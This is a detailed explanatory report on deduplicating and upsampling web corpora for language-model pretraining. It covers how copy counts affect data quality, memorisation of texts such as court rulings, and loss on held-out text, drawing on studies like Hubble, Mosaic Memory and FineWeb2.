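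*DataComp-LM* suggests that DCLM performed well despite the duplicates left in it either because only very large numbers of duplicates do harm or because deduplicating the whole corpus together removes too many good documents. According to the paper's appendix, the builders deduplicated the corpus in 100 separate parts, rather than ten. They chose parts of about 700 gigabytes because that size had worked best in smaller tests.

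Removing repeated passages may matter more than removing whole documents. When Wang and colleagues removed both duplicate documents and repeated passages from FineWeb-Edu, the average score rose to 52.90, and when they removed only repeated passages, it was 52.92. Keeping exactly one copy of each passage gave 52.14, less than a rule that kept several copies of short or rarely repeated passages, which fits the idea that small clusters are worth keeping. The benefit of removing passages is harder to reconcile with the failure of FineWeb's line-based methods, but Wang and colleagues merged very short lines before comparing them, and their own rule deleted only stretches of at least 100 characters, which leaves fewer gaps in the text.

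All these tests were short compared with the training of a large commercial or open model. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) also reports that about 80% of DCLM and FineWeb-Edu is near-duplicates. Citing earlier measurements, it puts the distinct text at 1.0 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens and 0.2 trillion of FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion. These are estimates of what a global search would leave, so the 80% is roughly the share of text it would remove, not the share of documents that have a copy. Wang and colleagues' search kept 16% of their version of FineWeb-Edu, which is consistent with the estimate for that collection.

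This repetition may not matter much in a run of a trillion tokens, but Su and colleagues were planning for 15 trillion, and they cite evidence that repeating data helps less after about four epochs. They built a globally deduplicated corpus with 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion of machine-written text. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from this corpus. It scored 70.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.3 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. The two models' data differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deduplication.

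Global deduplication would spread repetition evenly across DCLM's documents without adding any distinct text. If a developer drew 7.2 trillion tokens from DCLM as it stands, a document with one copy would appear about twice in training and a document with 100 copies about 190 times. After global deduplication, each would appear about seven times. FineWeb's tests used too few tokens to show whether even or uneven repetition is better.

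The cybersecurity result is probably the closest guide for someone who extracts court rulings from FineWeb to train a legal model. Like the cybersecurity corpus, the legal corpus would be a small, filtered selection that the model trains on more than once, and it would contain many copies of pages that did not change between crawls. A general model trained briefly on a sample of the whole web would rarely see more than one of those copies.

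## Is a document that many collections contain worth more?

A search for duplicates across collections shows which documents had copies and where the copies were. Corpus builders usually keep one copy and discard this information. Alrashed and Orabona argue that a document's presence in several collections is a useful sign of quality. Every web corpus has been filtered by someone, so a page that appears in two corpora has passed two filters, and each pass counts as a vote for the page. They compare this to labelling by several people, where agreement makes a label more trustworthy even if nobody knows the right answer.

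A builder who has deduplicated the merged corpus can also count the votes with almost no extra computation, by looking up which sources each cluster came from. Running a quality classifier over 300 billion tokens takes an estimated 8,000 GPU hours.

A document's presence in a second collection is further evidence of its quality only if the second collection's filter is at least partly independent of the first. Suppose half of all pages are good, and a filter keeps 60% of the good pages and 30% of the bad ones. Of the pages it keeps, 67% are good. If a second filter with the same rates decides independently, 80% of the pages that pass both are good (0.36/(0.36 + 0.09)). If the second filter always makes the same decisions as the first, the figure stays at 67%.

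### Are the filters independent?

The collections are only partly independent. The clearest problem is the overlap between C4 and CulturaX, because CulturaX's builders took much of its text from mC4. Of the 47.9 million Arabic documents found in at least two sources, 8.9 million (19%) are only in these two. A page that reached CulturaX through mC4 had already passed mC4's filter, so its presence in both is no stronger evidence of its worth than its presence in CulturaX alone.

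Most of the other sources also derive from Common Crawl, but from different snapshots. A page missing from one corpus may have failed its filter, or it may have been offline during the crawl. Pages that stay online for years have more chances to enter several corpora, so the number of corpora that contain a page partly measures how long it stayed online. Longevity may still be a sign of quality, but it isn't an independent assessment of it.

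Filters with similar rules also make the same mistakes. Alrashed and Orabona point out that many quality filters follow English conventions, such as expecting end-of-line punctuation, which informal Arabic text often lacks. Several collections could therefore exclude a good informal Arabic page for the same reason. Two different notices written from one template may also match as near-duplicates and be wrongly counted as agreement between their sources.

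### Training on text found in two sources

Alrashed and Orabona tested the idea by training models with 1.46 billion parameters on about 29 billion tokens each. Each score below is an average over several benchmarks, where 0 means random guessing and 1 means a perfect result.

| Training text | Arabic | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single source | 0.154 | 0.194 | 0.080 |
| All sources, deduplicated | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.089 |
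| Text in at least two sources | 0.161 | 0.204 | 0.087 |
| All sources, minus text found only in the best one | 0.144 | 0.191 | – |
| Text in at least two sources other than the best one | 0.152 | 0.203 | 0.087 |

The best single sources were ArabicWeb24 for Arabic, FineWeb-2 for Turkish and CulturaX for Hindi. Text found in at least two sources beat ArabicWeb24 by 4.5% and Turkish FineWeb-2 by 5.5%. In Arabic, it also beat FineWeb2-HQ, a corpus selected with a quality model.

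But the comparison with a single source mixes two effects, because the matched text also benefits from merging several corpora. The second row of the table shows the effect of merging and deduplication without any votes. In Turkish, they account for 4.8 percentage points of the 5.5-point gain. In Hindi, the matched text scored slightly lower than the full mixture. The votes added much only in Arabic. The paper gives a single score per corpus without error margins, so differences of 0.001 or 0.002 are probably not meaningful.

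The last two rows are better evidence that text found in several sources is of higher quality. When Alrashed and Orabona removed the text found only in FineWeb-2, the Turkish mixture's score fell from 0.203 to 0.191, while text found in at least two other sources still scored 0.203. Shared text therefore seems to be better than the average text in those other sources. The drop also suggests that the documents found only in FineWeb-2 were good.

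ArabicWeb24 was the best single source, though by votes alone it should have been one of the weaker ones. Only 28% of its documents also appear in another source, compared with more than half for C4, CulturaX and FineWeb-2. Alrashed and Orabona conclude that agreement between sources is sufficient for quality but not necessary. They suggest, but haven't tested, giving more weight to votes from better sources.

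The experiment doesn't fully support the word "sufficient". Before matching, the researchers had removed pages dominated by legal and policy boilerplate, the kind of text most likely to be widespread but poor in quality. They also tested only one threshold. About 25 billion Arabic tokens appear in three or more sources, and training a model on those would show whether requiring a third source helps.

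### Selecting documents or repeating them?

A builder can use copy counts to choose which documents to include or to decide how often to repeat them. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) separated these two uses in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*. They drew samples of 138 billion tokens from DCLM's 3.8 trillion and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each.

| Sample | Average of 22 tasks | MMLU |
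|---|---|---|
| Whole duplicate clusters, with all their copies | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Random documents after global deduplication | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Random documents from DCLM as it stands | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| One copy of each document that had at least seven | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| One copy of documents ranking high on both copy count and classifier score | 46.1 | 46.0 |

A document with many copies is more likely to appear in a random sample of DCLM, but because the sample takes less than 4% of the text, the document will rarely appear many times. Training on this sample gave better results than training on one drawn after global deduplication, in which every document had the same chance of being included. So documents with more copies were better on average. The sample of whole clusters also favoured such documents but kept all their copies, and it gave far worse results than any other sample did. On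 MMLU, which has four answer choices per question, its scores were no better than guessing.

The advantage of the random sample depends partly on how the deduplication was done. With another team's deduplicated version of DCLM, the 22-task average was 43.6, just 0.8 points below the random sample, though the MMLU score was still only 29.4. The paper also lists a sample chosen by copy count alone, but its scores are identical to those for global deduplication, so it may not be a separate result.

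Repeating good documents can still help when there isn't enough text. Fang and colleagues simulated this shortage by choosing 138 billion tokens from a pool of only 280 billion that already contained many duplicates. Repeating the documents with the best classifier scores up to five times gave 41.2, compared with 40.4 for a sample with as few repeats as possible.

### Rehydration in FineWeb2

The builders of *FineWeb2* use copy counts to repeat documents after deduplication, which they call rehydration. For each language, they start with the removal rate at each cluster size, which is the share of documents that their quality filters discarded, and turn these rates into weights in two steps:

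1. Give a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest removal rate, and a weight of 1 to every size with a removal rate above the overall rate.
2. Set the remaining weights by interpolating between these two points.

If the interpolation is linear, a cluster size with removal rate r gets the weight

w = 1 + 9 × (g − r)/(g − r_min)

where g is the overall removal rate and r_min is the lowest. Suppose the filters remove 50% of all documents but only 30% of those in clusters of the best size. A cluster size with a removal rate of 40% then gets a weight of 5.5.

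The weights apply to documents that passed the filters, so the method assumes that if the filters removed many documents of a certain cluster size, the remaining documents of that size are also worse than average. Removal rates closely match the results of separately trained models, which supports this assumption. In most of the languages the builders checked, unique pages and the most heavily copied ones get a weight of 1, and pages with a moderate number of copies get the highest weights.

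In tests on 350 billion tokens per language, rehydration generally improved the models, even in languages where deduplication had made little difference. The paper's main text shows the size of the gain only in a chart. The tests also don't show whether the gain came from which documents were selected or from repeating them. In a language with plenty of text, a run of this length uses only part of the weighted corpus, so a high weight mainly makes a document more likely to be included.

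These gains don't depend on different teams independently choosing the same document. All the copies come from Common Crawl and went through the same pipeline, so the cluster size reflects only how often a page was recrawled or reposted.

### The fixed weights of TxT360 and K2-V2

LLM360 had published a simpler rule with its *TxT360* corpus in October 2024, and *K2-V2* uses the same one. The rule assigns a fixed weight to each range of copy counts. The table shows these weights and how much of K2-V2's training text falls in each range. These amounts include web pages to which the builders had added machine-written questions and answers. The last column shows the share of text from ordinary web pages that comes from a subset chosen for quality and clear formatting.

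| Documents in cluster | Weight | Share of all training text | Web text from the quality subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 23.8% | 29% |
| 2–5 | 3 | 25.1% | 50% |
| 6–100 | 5 | 23.9% | 65% |
| 101–1,000 | 8 | 0.41% | 69% |
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0.0093% | 58% |

The weights rise much more slowly than the number of copies, except for pages with few copies. A page with two copies gets a weight of 3, so it counts for more than its two copies together did before deduplication.

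The highest weight is hard to justify from the builders' own analysis. They found that small clusters are often successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated over the years. Clusters of 1,000 or more usually contain generic templated text, such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. The FineWeb2 team criticises the rule for favouring the most copied documents and for using fixed ranges that won't suit corpora of different sizes.

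The mistake hardly matters for K2-V2, because documents with more than 1,000 copies make up about 0.01% of the training text (1.1 billion of 12.25 trillion tokens). Without deduplication, they would have taken up at least a hundred times as many tokens. The weights of 3 and 5 matter far more, because they apply to documents that make up 49% of the training text.

The final mixture may not follow the rule exactly. Dividing the published shares by the weights suggests that the rule roughly doubled the amount of web text, but according to LLM360, the rule expands *TxT360* from about 5 trillion tokens to more than 15 trillion. The builders may have adjusted the proportions again for K2-V2.

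### Did the fixed weights help?

LLM360 tested the rule on a model made up of eight 8-billion-parameter experts. The user hunterhector posted the scores in *add eval results*. The table gives the results for the web part of *TxT360* after 130,000 training steps, or about 520 billion tokens. HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense, and Natural Questions tests factual knowledge. The file lists two upsampled versions but contains no explanation of how they differ.

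| Test | FineWeb | TxT360, deduplicated only | TxT360, upsampled (two versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 75.7 | 70.3 | 72.0 and 72.6 |
| PIQA | 80.8 | 79.2 | 80.4 and 80.1 |
| Natural Questions | 13.7 | 20.0 | 21.3 and 19.9 |

Upsampling improved the common-sense scores by about one or two points and made no clear difference to factual knowledge. *TxT360* scored well above FineWeb on Natural Questions even without upsampling, so the upsampling weights can't be the reason for that lead.

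The accompanying text claims that the upsampled web data consistently outperforms FineWeb, but FineWeb scored higher on both common-sense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA. A mistake in the plotting code may have hidden this. The files for these two tests have two columns per model, but the code is written for one. In that version of the code, the line labelled upsampled *TxT360* in the two charts shows FineWeb's scores.

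The test also measured the effect of selecting documents more than the effect of repeating them. In *Upsampling experiment details*, egor-pakhomov asked how LLM360 had drawn its 1.5-trillion-token sample, and a team member replied that they believed it came from the full 15 trillion tokens after upsampling. A random tenth of that corpus would include a document with a weight of 5 about 41% of the time, but more than once only about 8% of the time. K2-V2 trained on 12.25 trillion tokens, so upsampling caused far more repetition in its training than in the test.

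### When copies are a sign of mass production

The evidence supports copy count as a sign of quality for web pages with a moderate number of copies. In K2-V2, the share of web text from the quality subset rises steadily up to 1,000 copies and then falls. Above 1,000 copies, the share is still twice as high as for unique pages. This is surprising because that group consists mainly of disclaimers and terms and conditions, but the selection may also have rewarded headings, lists and other clear formatting, which terms and conditions often have.

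When Zyphra built *Zyda-2*, it similarly found that large clusters usually contain poor material such as repeated advertisements and licence templates. Genuine works seldom have so many copies. In *Is the full data ready?*, the maintainers of *TxT360* told shizhediao2 that a file of medical papers was empty because no paper was likely to have more than 1,000 copies.

The number at which copies stop being a good sign varied with corpus size in FineWeb2, and it also depends on earlier filtering. Fang and colleagues set no upper limit when they selected documents with at least seven copies, and still got good results, probably because DCLM's quality classifier had already removed most of the mass-produced pages.

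A high count may also come from a single page that the crawler kept revisiting. The documentation for *TxT360* includes an example of a page with 166 copies from 57 snapshots. Judging by its address, it is a 2017 blog post about the anniversary of a range of televisions. The rule gives it a weight of 8, more than it gives any page with 100 copies or fewer.

For court rulings, agreement between collections is even weaker evidence of quality. A database that takes every decision a court publishes does not select for quality. If the same ruling appears in Open Legal Data and in a federal court's own collection, that shows only that both cover that court. K2-V2 nevertheless doubles the weight of a court opinion that has a copy, whether the copy came from another complete collection or from a website whose owner chose to republish that case.

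## How many copies does it take for a model to memorise a text?

Seeing a text twice instead of once does little by itself to make a model memorise it. In one experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters showed almost no trace of texts it had seen once in 500 billion tokens, a clear trace of those it had seen 16 times, and an almost unmistakable trace of those it had seen 64 times. The number of copies needed depends on the size of the model and the corpus, when in training the copies appear, and how memorisation is tested.

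### Early measurements

Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, each on a different version of C4: the original, one without near-duplicate documents, and one without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows how much of this output consisted of passages of at least 50 tokens that also occur in the training data.

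| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of 10 or 14 after one training pass, depending on the method, and by a factor of 6 or 9 after two. Much of the copying probably came from texts with very many copies, since C4 contained one sentence 61,036 times and one cluster of 250,933 near-duplicates. The experiment therefore shows that deduplication reduces copying, but not how many copies it takes for a model to memorise a text.

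Carlini and colleagues selected passages that occur between 2 and about 900 times in *The Pile* and tested whether GPT-Neo models, which were trained on that corpus, could complete them. The share of passages the models could complete rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 adds about as much as going from 50 to 500. A GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other web text, completed 6%. Most of GPT-Neo's completions therefore came from memory rather than guessing.

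The result also depends on how much text the tester supplies. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450. Someone who has the first page of a ruling can therefore extract more of it than someone who has only the first sentence.

Another of their tests is relevant to official notices, many of which open with the same words. For passages with 100 copies, 15.8% of the model's outputs matched the expected continuation, but 32.6% matched some text in the corpus, because the model often continued the prompt with words from a different training document. A test that checks only for one notice's continuation would miss this copying.

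Carlini and colleagues also tested the three C4 models. Removing repeated passages cut the memorised share from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, but did not help for those with more than about 100. They attribute this to the deduplication missing some versions of the most heavily copied passages.

A later comparison found a smaller benefit from deduplication. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) studied the Pythia models, which were trained on *The Pile*. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, did so for 1.62% of the sequences. Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the corpus memorised only slightly less. One possible reason is that these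 models made about one and a half passes over the smaller corpus, so they saw about half of its text twice. Deduplication would also not affect text that any good model could complete, which probably makes up some of the 1.62%.

A weakness of these studies is that texts with many copies also differ in kind from other texts. Many are software licences or snippets of code, which may be easier to predict. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, another family of models, completed passages with 138 to 158 copies more often than passages with 159 to 196. Most passages in the first group consisted mainly of blank space.

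### An experiment with random copy counts

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by choosing the number of copies of each text at random. They collected several kinds of text and included each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in training, or 0, 1, 16 or 256 times if it came from a smaller set. They inserted each copy into the training data as a separate document, between two ordinary documents from DCLM.

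The study used four models, one for each combination of size (1 billion or 8 billion parameters) and corpus (100 billion or 500 billion tokens). Each had a control model trained on the same data without the inserted texts. The insertions replaced only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and the models did as well as their controls on general benchmarks. The next section covers the harms of heavier repetition.

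The copy counts were assigned at random, so texts with 16 copies are, on average, no more inherently predictable than texts with none. If the model performs differently on the two groups, the copies are the cause.

The researchers also searched DCLM for existing copies of their texts and removed 7,540 documents. For longer texts, they looked for exact matches half as long as the text, so some near-copies with scattered changes may have remained. These shouldn't bias the comparison, because they would be equally common for texts with no inserted copies.

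### Detection and reproduction

One way to measure memorisation is to test whether the model's loss separates the inserted texts from similar texts that the researchers left out. The usual score is the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen left-out text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the AUC for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The biographies describe invented people, and the exam questions come from MMLU.

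| Copies | Book passages, 8B model | Book passages, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Exam questions, 8B model | Exam questions, 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

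The figures for a single copy are hard to tell from noise. Wei and colleagues got values between 0.46 and 0.55 when they ran the same test on the twin 8B model, which was not trained on any of these texts. MinK%++, a more refined test, detected a slight trace of single copies. For exam questions that appeared once in the 8B model's training data, it gave 0.58 for that model and 0.51 for the twin.

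A model can carry a detectable trace of a text without being able to reproduce it. The next table shows how many copies produced an effect in models trained on 100 billion tokens. The researchers tested only a few copy counts, so "4" means that the effect was visible at 4 copies but may begin at 2 or 3.

| Text | What the model had to do | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia and common-sense questions | Answer correctly more often | 1 |
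| Pairs of sentences with the same meaning | Prefer the version seen in training | 4 |
| Wikipedia passages | Have a measurably lower loss (8B) | 4 |
| Wikipedia passages | Reproduce 100 tokens exactly (8B) | 16 |
| Biographies | Supply a missing detail almost every time, given the surrounding text (8B) | 16 |
| Chats | Match a user's traits to the right one of ten usernames, 34% of the time (8B) | 64 |

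The model's answers to questions change early because a small change in probabilities can switch its choice between two closely matched answers. Exact reproduction is much harder, because every token has to be right. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, it will produce 100 correct tokens in a row only 0.6% of the time. At 0.99 it will do so 37% of the time, and at 0.999, 90%. The loss can therefore fall for a long time before any text becomes extractable, and then extraction can rise quickly.

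The inserted texts closest to court rulings came from European Court of Human Rights records. They were the opening sentences, which describe the person bringing the case. The researchers gave the model the text up to a personal detail and checked whether it supplied that detail. With 16 copies, the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens gave the correct detail nearly every time. Only the opening sentences of these records were inserted, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would remember the reasoning later in the records.

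Some details in a document are easier to extract than others. In the invented biographies, the model could supply email addresses even when the prompt contained little other information about the person. It could produce a long identification number when given the full preceding text, but not when given only the name. Failing to extract one detail is therefore weak evidence that the model has forgotten the others.

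### Model size, corpus size and timing

Larger models need fewer copies. In the detection table, the 1B model reaches 0.73 on book passages at 64 copies, and the 8B model reaches the same value at 16. The ratio is similar for biographies, but the 1B model scores lower on exam questions at 64 copies than the 8B model does at 16. So a model with an eighth of the parameters needs roughly four times as many copies, or somewhat more.

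Observational studies also find that larger models memorise more. Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages they could extract by 19 percentage points. Biderman and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised 95.6% of the sequences that the 70-million-parameter one had, but these made up only 19.7% of the larger model's total. The larger model had therefore memorised about five times as many sequences. A developer who uses a small model to predict what a large one will memorise will miss most of it.

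Models memorise a text less when the same number of copies is spread through a larger corpus, an effect Wei and colleagues call dilution. They inserted the same texts with the same counts into both of their corpora, and the models trained on the larger one, of 500 billion tokens, memorised less on nearly every test. A text with 16 copies comes up about once every 3,000 parameter updates in the shorter run and once every 15,000 in the longer one, so the model has more time to forget it between copies in the longer run.

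Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, though two corpus sizes are too few to establish an exact rule. *K2-V2* was trained on 12.25 trillion tokens, about 24 times as many as the longer Hubble runs. If memorisation depended only on relative frequency, 16 copies in Hubble would correspond to about 390 in K2-V2. But this calculation ignores model size, which lowers the number, so it shouldn't be treated as a safe limit.

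Memorisation also depends on when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained further 1B models with all the copies placed in one part of the run. When the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised even the texts that appeared 256 times. When they came in the last quarter, the model memorised more than it did with evenly spread copies. Tests during training showed that memorisation rose while the copies were appearing and faded once they stopped.

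Results from the Pythia models seem to contradict this. Biderman and colleagues looked at the first 23 million training sequences, about a sixth of the total. Of those the largest model had memorised by the end of that stretch, 92% were still memorised at the end of training. This is probably because *The Pile* contains natural copies of these sequences, which kept appearing later in training, whereas the copies in the Hubble experiment stopped completely. Model size may also matter, since the Pythia model has 12 times as many parameters.

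Placing a sensitive collection early in training, as Wei and colleagues recommend, does little to reduce memorisation if a web crawl supplies more copies of the same texts until the end. Many developers also save their best data for the final stage, when copies have the greatest effect. Court rulings will appear in that stage if the developer counts a case-law collection as high-quality data.

Removing a memorised text afterwards is difficult. Wei and colleagues tried three methods to make the 8B model forget half of the texts that had 256 copies while keeping the other half. All three also damaged the model's memory of the texts it was meant to keep.

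### Copies that are not identical

The Hubble experiment used exact copies, but two collections often contain slightly different versions of the same ruling. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether such versions add to a model's memorisation of a text. They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens and chose a different book for each. They inserted the original passage into its book once, along with nine copies in which they had replaced a fixed number of randomly chosen tokens with plausible alternatives. They then trained an existing model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books for one pass and tested whether they could tell from its loss which originals it had seen.

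| Versions inserted | AUC for the original |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

Nine exact copies raise the AUC by 0.31 over the original alone. Nine versions with 4 changed tokens raise it by 0.28, or 90% as much, and nine versions with about a third of their tokens changed raise it 29% as much as exact copies do.

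This happens because the loss is a sum over tokens. With 4 random changes per version, the original token at each position still appears in 9.6 of the ten versions on average, and the text before it is nearly the same each time. The model is therefore trained on almost the same prediction ten times. With 32 changes, the original token still appears in about 7 of the ten versions, but the text before it varies much more, which probably explains why the effect falls so far.

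A search for near-duplicates can easily miss such versions. If each passage were its own document, four well-spaced changes would alter 20 of its 96 five-token shingles. The original and a changed version would then have a Jaccard similarity of 76/116 ≈ 0.66, and two versions with changes in different places would have only 56/136 ≈ 0.41. A search that accurately applied a threshold of 0.8 would keep all ten versions. Shilov and colleagues also found that four evenly spaced changes were enough to avoid removal by a method that deletes repeated runs of 50 tokens.

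Unlike normal pre-training, their experiment trained a finished model on only 8.7 million more tokens, and all ten versions of a passage were in the same book. Its AUC values therefore can't be compared with those from Hubble. The comparison between exact and changed copies is more likely to hold in normal pre-training, but the 90% figure may differ in a run of trillions of tokens.

Near-copies are also common in real data. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the repeated passages they examined in *The Pile* had at least one near-copy with no more than 4 tokens changed. About 10% had as many of these near-copies as exact copies. Studies that count only exact copies, such as the one by Carlini and colleagues, therefore underestimate how often the model saw some passages. In Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*,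 Matthieu Meeus, one of the researchers, says people had assumed that removing exact copies would prevent memorisation.

In the earlier example of an anonymised ruling, replacing a surname changed 40 of 2,000 words, or 2%. That is less than the 4 tokens in 100 that barely weakened memorisation, so a model should memorise the ruling almost as well from the two versions as from two identical copies, except for the surname itself.

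Wei and colleagues trained models on sets of biographies in which every copy was a different machine-written paraphrase with the same facts. Given the original biography with one detail missing, the 8B model picked the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% after training on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on many paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. But training on paraphrased exam questions did not help the models answer the originals. A summary of a ruling may therefore strengthen a model's memory of the facts without making the ruling's wording easier to extract.

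### Copies in several collections

Small amounts of repetition within one source seem to have little effect on memorisation. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The model's training collection, *The Pile*, repeats some components up to three times but holds out a random selection of documents from each component. The training and held-out documents therefore differed only by chance, apart from their use in training. The two groups differed little on four measures of memorisation, which agrees with the Hubble results for one and four copies.

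But repeat counts add up across sources, as in the earlier example from *The Pile*. If source s has cₛ copies of a document after its own deduplication, and training uses each document in that source wₛ times, the model sees the document

r = Σ wₛ·cₛ

times. The table gives a made-up but realistic example for one court ruling.

| Source | Copies left in the source | Times used in training | Times the model sees the ruling |
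|---|---|---|---|
| Case-law collection | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| The court's own collection | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Research dataset based on the case-law collection | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Web corpus deduplicated by snapshot | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Second web corpus from the same crawl | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | | 16 |

No source accounts for more than five of the 16 exposures, and three of the five sources contain the ruling only once. Someone who checked each source separately would expect the model to retain almost nothing of it. But in the Hubble models with 8 billion parameters, 16 copies were enough for an AUC of 0.73 to 0.90, even with 500 billion tokens of other text.

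A search across the merged corpus can give the total number of copies, but only for versions that it matches as copies. If the court's version has different page headers and the research dataset has split the ruling into sections, the search may list two or three separate documents with lower counts, although the model would still be trained on the shared passages 16 times.

In the Pythia study, Wei and colleagues also cut part of *The Pile* into 50-token snippets and counted how many others had similar wording. For most of the 22 components, only a small fraction of the matches came from the same component. Components with more matches also tended to have a lower loss. This is a correlation across only 22 data points, so it can't show that the similar text caused the lower loss.

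FreeLaw was an exception, with most of its matches inside FreeLaw itself. The researchers estimated that leaving FreeLaw out of training would noticeably raise the model's loss on court opinions, while leaving out most other components would barely change its loss on their texts. This fits with court opinions containing a lot of standard wording.

The researchers indexed only 4.4% of the corpus, so if a ruling had one copy in another source, a given passage from that copy had about a 4% chance of being in the index. The result therefore doesn't show that such copies are rare. *The Pile* has just one dedicated case-law collection, whereas a corpus merged today may have several.

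Adding collections to a corpus dilutes only the texts that the new collections don't contain. If a corpus grows from 500 billion to a trillion tokens and the repeat count of a court ruling rises from 8 to 16, the ruling is as frequent as before. If the new material is mostly case law, the count may grow faster than the corpus, which would make the ruling easier to memorise.

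## What does repeated text cost a model beyond memorisation?

Repeated text can also make a model worse at predicting text it has never seen. The size of the effect depends on whether training repeats the whole corpus a few times or a small part of it many times.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, tested what happens when a whole corpus is repeated. They trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four epochs on 44 billion distinct tokens, and another of the same size for one epoch on 178 billion. Both models saw about the same number of tokens, and the first model's final loss on held-out text was only 0.5% higher. In runs of 44 epochs, however, the loss began to rise partway through training.

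When deduplication misses some duplicates, the model sees most documents once and a few of them dozens or thousands of times. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, imitated this by taking 90% of the training tokens from text used once and 10% from a small set that they repeated. Repeating the set a few times or a very large number of times did little damage, but intermediate numbers of repeats did a surprising amount. They extrapolated that repeating data only twice could noticeably harm a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. But they trained all their models on the same amount of text, so the small ones got far more training per parameter than the large ones. They acknowledged that a better balance between model size and amount of training text would shift the harmful range.

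### The most damaging repeat count

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, ran a similar experiment in which the amount of training text grows with the model. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. The standard budget was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of computation. Again, 10% of the tokens came from a repeated pool. The team kept that share fixed and varied only the pool's size and the number of repeats.

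The largest model trained on 6.9 billion tokens, of which 690 million were repeated text. That could be ten copies of a 69-million-token pool or 3,000 copies of a 230,000-token pool. The loss on held-out text was highest between these extremes, at about 155 copies of 4.5 million tokens, roughly the length of 850 German federal court rulings. For the smallest model, it was highest at about 1,400 copies of 50,000 tokens.

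Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated this for 25 combinations of model size and training length. In the worst case for each, test loss was between 1.0% and 4.2% higher than without repetition. None of the test documents appeared in training, so repetition had made the models worse at predicting new text from the same corpus.

The exact repeat counts are uncertain. The peaks are broad, and Chudnovsky and colleagues trained only one model per setting and estimated the worst count from a fitted curve. They also used only one corpus and one model design.

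### Compute-equivalent loss

An increase of 3% in the loss sounds small, so Chudnovsky and colleagues converted it into wasted computation. They first fitted a curve to the six models that they had trained without repetition on the standard budget:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317)

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and 2.365 is the loss that the curve approaches with unlimited computation. For each run with repetition, they used the curve to find C\*, the amount of computation that would have reached the same loss without repetition. The compute-equivalent loss is

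CEL = 1 − C\*/C

For the 344-million-parameter model, C is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹, and the curve gives a loss of 2.93. The worst run ended with a loss of about 3.01, which the curve reaches with 67% of that computation. The compute-equivalent loss is therefore 0.33, as if a third of the computation had been wasted.

The conversion gives such a large figure because most of the loss would remain however long the model trained. More computation could remove only 0.56 of the 2.93, and the repetition added 0.08, about 14% of the removable part. The loss also falls slowly with more computation, so removing the added 0.08 takes a lot of extra training.

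Repeated text made up 10% of the training tokens. If the copies had neither helped nor harmed the model, the compute-equivalent loss would have been about 0.10. The actual loss was higher, so the copies must have undone some of what the model learned from the other 90%. The same is true of the smaller models, whose worst cases ranged from 0.19 for the two smallest to 0.26 for the model with 153 million parameters.

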